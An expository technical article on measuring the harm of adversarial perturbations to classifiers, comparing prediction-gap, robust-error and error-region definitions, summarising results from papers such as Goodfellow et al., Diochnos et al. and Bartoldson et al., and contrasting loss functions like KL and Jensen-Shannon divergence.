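# Measuring the harm of adversarial inputs by the gap between clean and perturbed predictions

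## Perturbed inputs and the idea of a prediction gap

A trained machine-learning model is a fixed function that takes an input, such as a photograph, an email or a PDF file, and returns a prediction. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate, usually small change to the input, made to alter the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes a test-time adversary, who alters the input after training, from a training-time adversary, who alters the data before learning begins. Researchers call the first kind of attack evasion and the second poisoning. The taxonomy of attacks listed in the OECD's AI Policy Navigator covers both, and its real-world cases include stop signs that a model classified as speed limit signs.

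A prediction gap measures the harm from evasion. Evasion changes only the input, not the model, so anyone with both versions of the input can run the model on each and compare the predictions.

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's colour values by 0.007, some up and some down, and tested it on GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs. The shift is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and people cannot tell the two pictures apart. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

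Goodfellow and colleagues explain that small changes to an input can shift a prediction a lot because their effects add up. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and summing the results. If an attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If $m$ is 0.01 (an invented figure) and $\epsilon$ is 1/255, the score rises by 5.9, which is enough to take a probability from 5% to 95% in a simple two-class model. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur.

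The effects of random changes to an input mostly cancel out. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the model still classified about half of them correctly. Perturbations roughly a sixteenth as strong, but computed for that model, reduced its accuracy to zero. This is why researchers focus on the worst perturbation within a limit rather than the average one.

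Two groups developed these attacks at about the same time. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered malicious PDF files step by step until a detector classified them as legitimate. Earlier evasion work had covered only linear classifiers and a few similar ones, but their method also worked on neural networks. Later in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep image networks, including a set of altered pictures that a network all labelled "ostrich", and introduced the term "adversarial examples".

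The term has since widened. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, applies it to any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, taken to confuse a vision model. Nobody made that photograph by perturbing an earlier image, so it has no clean version to run the model on, and its prediction gap is undefined however badly the model does.

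### The allowed set

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the clean input (before any attacker changes it) and $x'$ is the perturbed input that the model receives. The output $f(x)$ may be a label, a list of class probabilities or a number. Some models return several of these at once. For example, the medical-imaging network in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) predicts a class label and two coordinates for an object's location.

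The allowed set $B(x)$ contains all the perturbed inputs that the attacker may make from $x$. It includes $x$ itself, since the attacker may do nothing. Some restriction is necessary, because an attacker with a free hand could swap the panda for a real gibbon, and a changed prediction would then be no fault of the model. For images the usual restriction is a distance limit. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, so that $x' = x + \delta$, and its size may not exceed $\epsilon$. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still sets the problem up in this way. Two measures of size are common:

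$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The formula on the left gives the largest change to any single pixel value, and the one on the right gives the Euclidean length of the whole change. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A largest-change limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move a stored value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and change every other value in the picture by up to 8 as well. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models trained to resist attacks. The largest-change limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of pictures 32 pixels square, and 4/255 for ImageNet. For a separate group of CIFAR-10 models, the limit is a Euclidean length of 0.5.

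The Euclidean limit restricts the combined change across all the colour values in a picture. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 of these values. Under a limit of 0.5, the attacker can change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or change all of them by about 2.3/255. Changing all of them by 8/255 would give a Euclidean distance of 1.74, more than three times the limit. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) converts a largest-change limit to a Euclidean one by multiplying it by the square root of the number of input values, which keeps the typical change per pixel the same. A Euclidean limit of 0.5 therefore allows a smaller typical change per pixel in a large picture than in a small one.

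Outside image research, a simple limit on the distance between clean and perturbed inputs often describes real attacks poorly. Biggio and colleagues point out that someone making a malicious PDF can feasibly add content to the file but not remove it, and that a spammer can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the distance-limited attacker "highly limited" as a representation of real threats. They still defend its use because a model that fails against this attacker will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though passing the test is much weaker evidence that a model is robust.

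### From total error to the gap

The prediction gap is the loss between what the model predicts on the clean input and what it predicts on the perturbed one:

$$\text{gap}(x, x') = \ell\big(f(x), f(x')\big), \qquad \text{worst case:}\ \max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss function that turns the difference into a number. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if two labels differ and 0 if they agree. The panda picture has a gap of 1 under this loss. In terms of probabilities, "panda" fell by at least 57 points, because 99.3% for "gibbon" leaves at most 0.7% for everything else. Neither calculation uses the fact that the animal is a panda. The reference point is the clean prediction, right or wrong, because it is what the model predicts without the attack. Other reference points are possible, most obviously the true label.

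Published results are mostly for a different quantity, the robust error, which is the share of inputs for which the model's prediction differs from the clean input's true label under at least one allowed perturbation. This includes all the mistakes the model already makes on clean inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts. The first is the clean error, the share of clean inputs the model gets wrong. The second, which is the only part the attacker causes, is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

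In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built a CIFAR-10 network that was right on 87.3% of clean pictures and on 45.8% under their strongest attack. Its error under attack was 54.2%, but 12.7 points of that matched the error it already had on clean pictures. The table compares this result with the figures Bunzel collects for 98 contemporary and later models, and with a model that gives the same answer to every picture.

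| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Clean error | Error under attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Mądry and colleagues | 12.7% | 54.2% | 41.5 points |
| Average of 98 models in Bunzel | 12.5% | 46.6% | 34.1 points |
| Most robust of the 98 | 6.4% | 24.7% | 18.3 points |
| Same answer to every picture | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The difference in the last column is still not quite the prediction gap. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note, an attacker can also move a prediction from one wrong class to another, which changes the label and leaves the accuracy alone. If the measured errors are taken as exact, the share of pictures whose label the attacker can change lies somewhere between the difference and the full error under attack, so between 41.5% and 54.2% for the 2017 network. (They are not exact. A search can miss a perturbation that would have worked, and the true robust error may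 be higher.)

The bottom row of the table shows that a model can get a perfect score on this measure by ignoring its input. If $f$ returns the same answer for every input, then $f(x) = f(x')$ for any perturbation, and the gap is zero under any loss that gives 0 to identical predictions.

This has also happened in practice. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer searches at each training step for perturbed versions of the training inputs on which the current model does badly, then adjusts the model to label them correctly. When Mądry and colleagues did this with small networks and a strong attack, the networks ended up "always predicting a fixed class", although the same networks could learn to classify accurately when trained on clean pictures.

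Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which a classifier that always gives the same answer beats a perfectly accurate one even on robust error. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width $\epsilon$, label the strips alternately negative and positive, and allow the attacker to move any point by up to $\epsilon$. A classifier that has learned the strips perfectly has a clean error of 0, but its robust error is 100% because a strip with the other label is always within reach. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error and a robust error of 50%. When the attacker moves a point $x$ to $x'$ in a strip with the other label, the perfect classifier's new answer is correct for $x'$. It counts as an error only because robust error is measured against the label of $x$.

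The same problem arises with images when the limit is too large. Mądry and colleagues remark about an earlier experiment that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey. Every allowed set then contains the same grey image. The model has to give that image some label, so each clean picture with a different predicted label has a worst-case gap of 1. At that limit, only models that predict the same label for every image have no gap anywhere. A small gap is worth having only if the allowed set is tight enough that the right answer doesn't change, and if somebody has also checked the clean error.

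### Who has which input

In a real attack, the clean input usually belongs to the attacker. Someone sending a malicious PDF, for example, has the original file $x$, chooses $x'$ from $B(x)$ and sends only $x'$. The attacker may know everything about $f$ ("white box"), next to nothing ("black box") or something in between. Biggio and colleagues also study an intermediate case, where the attacker knows the type of classifier but not the trained model, collects similar data, trains a substitute and attacks that. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows everything about it except secrets that are easy to replace, such as random numbers that the defender draws afresh for each input. Attackers also differ in which changes of prediction are useful to them. A malware author gains when a malicious file is classified as harmless, but may gain nothing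 when a harmless file is classified as malicious.

An evaluator in a laboratory is much better placed, because they start from a test set, perturb the inputs themselves, and so have both $x$ and $x'$, usually with the true label of $x$. Every figure in the table above comes from this kind of evaluation. Goodfellow explains that evaluators start from labelled clean pictures because paying people to label each attacked image would be slow and expensive. They instead reuse the label of the nearby clean picture, and choose the distance limit so that the label should still hold. This is also why Goodfellow calls the distance-limited attack a "toy game", useful for basic research but not a model of real security problems. The prediction gap doesn't require the label, but it relies on the same assumption about the limit, since a changed prediction is a harm only where the answer should have stayed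 the same.

The defender, who runs the deployed model, has only $x'$ and does not know whether anyone altered it. A mail server scanning an attachment can compute $f(x')$ and must use that to decide whether to let the file through. It cannot compute $f(x)$, because the original file never left the attacker's machine. The defender can still use the inverse set, which contains all the clean inputs from which $x'$ could have been made, but that set is only as reliable as the defender's guess about what the attacker could change.

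## What the perturbed prediction is compared with

An evaluator who has the clean input, the perturbed input and the label still has to decide what $f(x')$ should have been. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three answers in the literature. Here $c(x)$ is the true label of $x$, and the attacker succeeds on $x$ if some $x'$ in the allowed set $B(x)$ meets the condition in the middle column.

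| Definition | The attack succeeds if | What the evaluator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f(x') \neq f(x)$ | The model's prediction on the clean input |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x') \neq c(x)$ | The true label of the clean input |
| Error region | $f(x') \neq c(x')$ | The true label of every perturbed input the attacker could make |

The share of inputs on which the attacker succeeds is the risk. Under prediction change, the risk is the average worst-case prediction gap with the 0-1 loss. Under corrupted instance it is the robust error, and the name reflects the idea that the model's job is to recover the label of the original from a damaged copy. The error region is the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, and the attacker's aim is to push $x$ into it. Diochnos and colleagues prefer this last definition because it is the only one that guarantees the model is wrong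 about the input it actually receives. (There are variants. Suggala and colleagues require $f(x')$ to differ from both true labels, and the self-consistent robust error compares the model's class probabilities at $x'$ with the true ones at $x'$.)

The three require very different amounts of labelling. Prediction change needs two runs of the model and no labels. Corrupted instance needs one label per clean input, which any labelled test set supplies. Error region would require the evaluator to label every input in the allowed set. With a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values, so the allowed set can contain $17^{3072}$ pictures, a number with 3,780 digits. Nobody can label that many, so evaluators who care about the true label at $x'$ can label only the few perturbed inputs that an attack produces.

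Often the choice makes no difference. Suppose that the model is right on the clean input, so $f(x) = c(x)$, and that the true label does not change nearby, so $c(x') = c(x)$ for every $x'$ in $B(x)$. Then

$$f(x) = c(x) = c(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x),$$

and all three conditions compare $f(x')$ with the same label. Either all of them hold or none does.

If only one assumption holds, two of the definitions still agree. When the true label is constant near $x$ but the model is wrong on $x$, the corrupted instance and error region definitions agree, and the prediction change definition can differ from them. When the model is right on $x$ but the true label changes nearby, the prediction change and corrupted instance definitions agree, and the error region definition can differ from them.

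### One attack, three numbers

Mistakes on clean inputs are enough to make the figures differ. In an invented test of 1,000 inputs, the model gets 900 right. A fixed attack makes one perturbed version of each input without changing its true label.

| Clean prediction | Perturbed prediction | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 600 |
| Right | Wrong | 300 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | 30 |
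| Wrong | The same wrong label | 50 |

The model is right on 620 perturbed inputs, so accuracy falls by 28 points, from 90% to 62%. Its prediction changes on 350 inputs, or 35%. It changes from right to wrong on 300, or 30%.

The 28-point fall is the average excess loss, meaning the loss against the true label on $x'$ minus the loss on $x$. With the 0-1 loss, this difference is 1 for the 300 new mistakes, −1 for the 20 accidental corrections and 0 for every other input, so the corrections cancel some of the new mistakes. The 35% figure counts every changed prediction, so nothing cancels, but it includes 50 inputs on which the attack created no new mistake. An evaluator without labels can compute only the 35% figure.

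That figure still limits how bad the error can be. For any single input,

$$\mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq c(x)] \;\leq\; \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq c(x)] \;+\; \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq f(x)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. To see why, suppose the left side is 1. If the model was already wrong on $x$, the first term on the right is 1. If it was right on $x$, then $f(x')$ differs from $c(x)$ and therefore from $f(x)$, and the second term is 1. Averaging over all inputs gives

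$$\text{error on perturbed inputs} \;\leq\; \text{clean error} + \text{share of predictions changed}.$$

In the example, the left side is 38% and the right side is 10% + 35% = 45%. The 7-point difference comes from the 50 inputs on which the perturbation changed a wrong prediction. The 30 that changed to another wrong prediction each count twice on the right and once on the left, and the 20 that changed to the correct prediction each count twice on the right and not at all on the left.

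The inequality is useful when labels are scarce. A developer can measure the clean error once on a labelled sample, then attack a much larger set of unlabelled inputs from the same source and measure the gap between clean and perturbed predictions. The sum of the clean error and this gap is an upper bound on the error under that attack.

The 20 corrections happen only because this attack ignores the labels. An attack that simply tries to change the prediction will sometimes correct a wrong one. An attacker who knows the labels and wants $f(x') \neq c(x)$ has no reason to do this, and can leave $x$ unchanged on the 100 inputs that the model already gets wrong. The worst-case loss against $c(x)$ is therefore never lower than the clean loss. In the example, the 20 inputs would stay wrong, so the error would rise to 40% and accuracy would fall by 30 points, exactly the share of predictions that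 change for the worse.

Against a worst-case attacker, the share of predictions that can change is at least the rise in error and at most the full robust error. The lower limit follows from the inequality above. The upper limit holds because two different predictions within the allowed set cannot both equal $c(x)$, so every input whose prediction the attacker can change counts toward the robust error. Both limits use only the label of the clean input, so they hold even if the true label changes nearby. They do not bound error region, which can differ from the other two measures by far more than a few points.

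### When the true label changes nearby

Diochnos and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a string of $n$ random bits, and the true label is "yes" if certain bits are all 1 and "no" otherwise, a rule called a monotone conjunction. The model is also a monotone conjunction, but it may use the wrong bits. The attacker flips bits, and robustness is the average number of flips the attacker needs to succeed.

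Let the model's rule contain $k_f$ bits and the true rule $k_c$ bits. Under prediction change, the robustness is exactly

$$\frac{k_f}{2} + 2^{-k_f}.$$

The first term covers strings on which the model outputs "no". The attacker has to turn every 0 among the model's $k_f$ bits into a 1, and on average half of those bits are 0. The second term covers the rare strings on which the model outputs "yes", where flipping one of those bits is enough. Diochnos and colleagues prove that the robustness lies between $k_f/4$ and $k_f + 1/2$ under the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, it lies between $m/16$ and $m + 1$, where $m = \min(k_f, k_c)$ is the length of the shorter rule, unless the two rules are identical, in which case no attack can succeed and the robustness is infinite.

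They then trained models on strings of 100 bits, averaging over 500 runs for each length of true rule. One learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits to be 1, and drops a bit from the rule whenever a "yes" example has a 0 in that position. If the true rule has 20 bits, only about one string in a million is a "yes". A training set of 7,232 strings almost never contains one, so the algorithm drops nothing and the model predicts "no" for practically every string. Its clean error is about one in a million.

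| Average flips needed | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule of 20 bits, model's rule of 100 | 50 | about 50 | about 10 |
| True rule of 8 bits, learned exactly | 4 | 4 | infinite |

In the upper row, the attacker flips the ten or so 0s among the 20 bits that matter. The true answer is now "yes", but the model still predicts "no". The prediction gap is therefore zero even though the model is wrong, and it stays at zero until the attacker has made about 40 more flips. The model looks five times as robust as it is because its prediction doesn't change when it should.

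The lower row shows the opposite case. It uses a second algorithm, which searches only rules of up to 8 bits and finds the true rule exactly when the rule is that short. The model is then correct on every possible string, so although four flips on average change its prediction, the new prediction is also correct. When the true rule has 20 bits or more, this algorithm returns an 8-bit rule, and all three measures are close. The disagreement between definitions therefore depends on the model as well as the problem.

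The error-region standard is still demanding for an imperfect model. Diochnos and colleagues prove that, for any labelling problem on uniformly random strings of $n$ bits, an attacker can raise the error-region risk of a model with 1% clean error to 50% with about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ flips. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips. Twice as many raise the risk to 99%. The proof uses the fact that if a set contains 1% of all strings, the strings within $r$ flips of it make up at least a certain share of the total, whatever the set's shape. The error region is such a set, so most inputs are close to it. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not cover distributions like those of real images or voices.

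Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, make a related argument about the same two label-based definitions, under different names. They call error region "exact in the ball", because the model has to match the true function exactly at every point within the attacker's reach (the "ball" around $x$). They call corrupted instance "constant in the ball", because the model has to give the label of $x$ at all of those points. They object to the constant version mainly because the true function itself can have positive risk under it, as it does in the alternating strips of Zhang and colleagues.

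Parity is the extreme case. Let the label say whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer, so against an attacker with a single flip the true function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100%. A function that ignores the input and always says "odd" has a risk of 50% on random strings. Monotone conjunctions behave the same way, as Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves. With one flip and a true rule of $k$ bits, the attacker beats the true function when all $k$ bits are 1, and also when exactly one of them is 0, which gives

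$$\frac{1}{2^k} + \frac{k}{2^k} = \frac{k+1}{2^k}.$$

Always answering "no" fails only when all $k$ bits are 1, so its risk is $1/2^k$. For a rule of three bits, the true function has a risk of 50% and the constant answer 12.5%. Training a model to minimise this risk would produce the constant answer.

A difficulty with the exact version is that a learner has to be right about points where it has no data. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example. Suppose the true label is either the first bit of the string or the second bit, and the two bits are equal in all the data. Then no amount of training data can show which rule is true, and on ordinary test data it doesn't matter. But if the attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and whatever the model answers is wrong under one of them. Averaged over the two possible rules, the exact-in-the-ball risk is therefore at least 50% for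 any model. The learner could avoid this by asking for the true labels of strings it chooses itself, but most training data doesn't come with a way to do that.

Gourdeau's thesis concludes that the choice should depend on the problem, which seems right. The classes in CIFAR-10 mostly lie far apart, so a small perturbation will not turn a boat into a dog. The correct label changes more easily for handwritten digits, since a few added strokes make a 3 into an 8, and some digits could be a 1 or a 7 even before they are perturbed. For images, people can check whether the correct answer has stayed the same by looking at the attacked pictures.

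### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their label

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did this for CIFAR-10. They had trained a network that correctly classified 93.68% of clean test pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, at a limit of 8/255, the best result at the time. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked pictures. Three members of the team labelled all 2,629 and noted whether their confidence was high or low. GPT-4 also labelled them.

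People labelled only about 64% of these difficult pictures correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, so about one attacked picture in ten no longer looked to them like its labelled class. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the difficult pictures correctly and would reach 85.31% overall on the same assumption.

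Bartoldson and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which a picture was valid if two of the four labellers got it right or one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 pictures (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. Some showed nothing recognisable. For 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else.

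The definitions give different results on those pictures. Suppose the attack has made a picture labelled "horse" look like a deer, and both the network and the people classify it as "deer". Under corrupted instance, this is an error. Under prediction change, it is a successful attack if the network predicted "horse" before. Under error region, the network is correct if the labellers' majority view is taken as the true label. Counting all such pictures as correct would raise the network's score by nearly 3 points, though an attacker aiming for the error region might have found other perturbations that worked. Bartoldson and colleagues instead remove all 727 invalid pictures from the test, which raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

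The study is small, and 10% probably overestimates the attack's own effect. The labellers' accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean versions, which implies that they also got at least a tenth of the clean versions wrong. Pictures that were hard to begin with could account for up to 3 of the 10 points. But the attack targeted the network, not people, so the 90% figure does not show how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool them.

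In a separate calculation in the same paper, Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated pictures, fitted curves to the results and extended them. The curves also level off near 90% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use. They take the match between the two 90% figures as a sign that invalid pictures cause the ceiling. That may be right, but the curves extend far beyond the best network anyone had trained.

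Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, study the same ceiling theoretically. Some pictures have no certain label, such as one that could show a cat or the back of a dog, so even the best possible classifier makes some errors on them. A robust classifier has to give one answer across a whole neighbourhood, which in effect blends the label probabilities of all the points in it. Near a boundary between classes, this adds to the unavoidable error. Certified robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly and for which it can be proved that no allowed perturbation changes the label. Zhang and Sun calculate that it cannot exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10, yet the best networks score higher than that under attack at 8/255. This is not strictly a contradiction, because attacks can miss perturbations that would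 work, but the calculation depends on an estimate of label uncertainty that may be too pessimistic.

Wu, Song and colleagues have since narrowly beaten the 73.71% record. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, they reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean pictures. They trained a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small patches, for far longer than earlier ones. Their result appears to be the highest that still stands for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It is absent from RobustBench, the public leaderboard for these tests, which in April 2026 still ranked the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first. A smaller vision transformer by Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, reached 72.03%.

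MeanSparse, which adds an extra processing step to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, scored higher, at 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that step lowered the score to 73.10%. The most robust of the 98 models in Bunzel's collection has the same AutoAttack scores as MeanSparse, so its 24.7% error under attack is probably about 2 points too low. Huang and colleagues explain that RobustBench also excludes models that rely on randomness or on an optimisation loop at prediction time, because adapted attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of resources.

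All of these figures use the label of the clean image, so they are corrupted-instance results. If we treat the measured errors as exact, we can use the upper and lower limits on the share of changed predictions to convert these figures into ranges for the prediction gap.

| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Clean error | Error under attack | Share of predictions the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 6.3% | 26.3% | 20.0% to 26.3% |
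| Wu and colleagues | 4.2% | 25.0% | 20.8% to 25.0% |

The newer network loses slightly more accuracy to the attack, 20.8 points against 20.0, but it still makes fewer errors under attack because it makes fewer mistakes on clean pictures. The possible ranges of the two networks' prediction gaps overlap, so which network has the smaller gap cannot be determined from the published figures. That would require attacking the pictures each network already gets wrong and counting how many of those predictions change.

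## Loss functions for class predictions

Most of the figures so far use the 0-1 loss, which depends only on the predicted label. But a classifier usually gives every class a probability and reports the class with the highest one, so an attacker can change those probabilities a lot without changing the label. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) describes attacks that do this, some lowering the model's confidence and others raising it. They worked on two common types of image network with few queries. Because they leave the label unchanged, their gap under the 0-1 loss is zero.

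Losses that compare the whole lists of probabilities capture such changes, but which changes count as worst depends on the loss. Let $p$ be the list of probabilities on the clean input and $q$ the list on the perturbed input. Three invented cases with two classes show how the losses differ.

| Case | Clean $p$ | Perturbed $q$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) | A near-tie tips the other way |
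| B | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.60, 0.40) | Near-certainty turns into doubt |
| C | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.9999, 0.0001) | Confidence turns into near-certainty |

### Definitions

Applied to $p$ and $q$, the 0-1 loss compares only the most probable class in each list. The margin is a finer measure of the same thing. If $k$ is the top class on the clean input, its margin is its probability minus that of its closest rival, and the loss is the drop in this margin:

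$$\Big(p_k - \max_{j \neq k} p_j\Big) - \Big(q_k - \max_{j \neq k} q_j\Big)$$

In case B the margin drops from 0.98 to 0.20 under the attack, but the label does not change. In case C the margin grows, so the drop is negative.

Total variation and squared error use the differences between the probabilities:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i| \qquad\qquad \text{SE}(p, q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

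Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the same event, such as "the class is 1 or 4". Some papers, including *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), leave out the ½, which doubles every value.

KL divergence uses ratios instead:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For each class, the logarithm measures the factor by which the attack lowered the probability, and the clean probabilities weight these terms. In case C this gives $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.9999) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.0001) = -0.095 + 0.691 = 0.596$. If the attack reduces any class from a positive probability to zero, the divergence is infinite. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the KL divergence from perturbed to clean, which generally has a different value.

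If the clean probabilities are right, the KL divergence from clean to perturbed predictions, $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, is the average amount by which the attack raises the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class, and it is the surrogate loss that developers most often minimise in training. In case C, the attack lowers the cross-entropy by 0.105 in the 90% of cases where class 1 is true and raises it by 6.9 in the other 10%.

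In *Understanding Adversarial Behavior of DNNs by Disentangling Non-Robust and Robust Components*, Shi, Liao and colleagues (2019) use this divergence to measure adversarial behaviour. They argue that a well-trained model's clean output is close to the true label, so comparing $q$ with either one gives similar results. But the results can differ. If class 1 is the true label in case C, the clean output is within 0.10 of the label, yet the cross-entropy on the perturbed input is 0.0001 and the KL divergence from the clean output is 0.596.

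Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both lists with their average:

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

Each class has at least half as much probability under $m$ as under $p$ or $q$, so neither $p/m$ nor $q/m$ can exceed 2. The divergence is therefore at most $\ln 2$, about 0.693, even when $p$ and $q$ have no class in common. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) gives this bound as a reason for the divergence's popularity.

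Rényi divergence is a family of losses with an adjustable order $\alpha$, which can be any positive number except 1:

$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \sum_i p_i^{\alpha} q_i^{1-\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ becomes the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio $p_i/q_i$, so it depends only on the class whose probability falls by the largest factor. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the divergence never decreases as $\alpha$ increases.

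| Loss | Range | Symmetric | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 on the top label | 0 or 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Drop in margin | −1 to 2 | No | No |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Squared error | 0 to 2 | Yes | No, but its square root does |
| KL | 0 to infinity | No | No |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to 0.693 | Yes | No, but its square root does |
| Rényi | 0 to infinity | Only at order ½ | No |

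A loss satisfies the triangle inequality if the loss between two predictions is never more than the total loss of going from one to the other through a third. This property is useful for bounding a gap that nobody can measure directly. Squared error and the Jensen-Shannon divergence both violate it. The squared error between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 2, but the total through (½, ½) is only 1. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) uses the same three points as a counterexample for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.693 directly and 0.432 in total through the midpoint.

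### Why the worst case depends on the loss

| Loss | A | B | C | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 on the top label | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Drop in margin | 0.20 | 0.78 | −0.20 | B |
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.390 | 0.100 | B |
| Squared error | 0.020 | 0.304 | 0.020 | B |
| KL, clean to perturbed | 0.020 | 0.459 | 0.596 | C |
| KL, perturbed to clean | 0.020 | 1.175 | 0.105 | B |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.005 | 0.143 | 0.036 | B |
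| Rényi, order ½ | 0.010 | 0.363 | 0.099 | B |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.040 | 0.491 | 4.613 | C |

With two classes, the 0-1 loss depends only on whether a probability crosses one half. In case A, the probability crosses one half after moving 10 points. In case B, it moves nearly four times as far but stops at 0.60, so the move does not affect the loss.

Total variation and squared error depend on how far the probabilities move, not on where they start. A and C both move by about 10 points, so they get equal scores under both measures. Squaring gives large moves more weight relative to small ones, so B is about 15 times as bad as A under squared error but only 3.9 times under total variation.

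KL divergence depends on the ratio between the clean and perturbed probabilities. In case C, class 2 loses only 10 points of probability, but it becomes a thousand times less likely. Each further tenfold drop would add about 0.23 to the divergence and almost nothing to the total variation. In case B, the probability of class 1 falls by a factor of only 1.65. Class 2 becomes 40 times more likely, but its ratio has a weight of only 0.01, which is its clean probability.

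Reversing the KL divergence changes the weights. In case C, the thousandfold ratio now has a weight of 0.0001, and the divergence falls from 0.596 to 0.105. In case B, the fortyfold ratio now has a weight of 0.40, and the divergence rises to 1.175. The divergence from clean to perturbed is therefore large when the attack pushes the probability of a plausible class close to zero, while the divergence from perturbed to clean is large when the attack makes a class plausible after the clean model gave it a probability close to zero.

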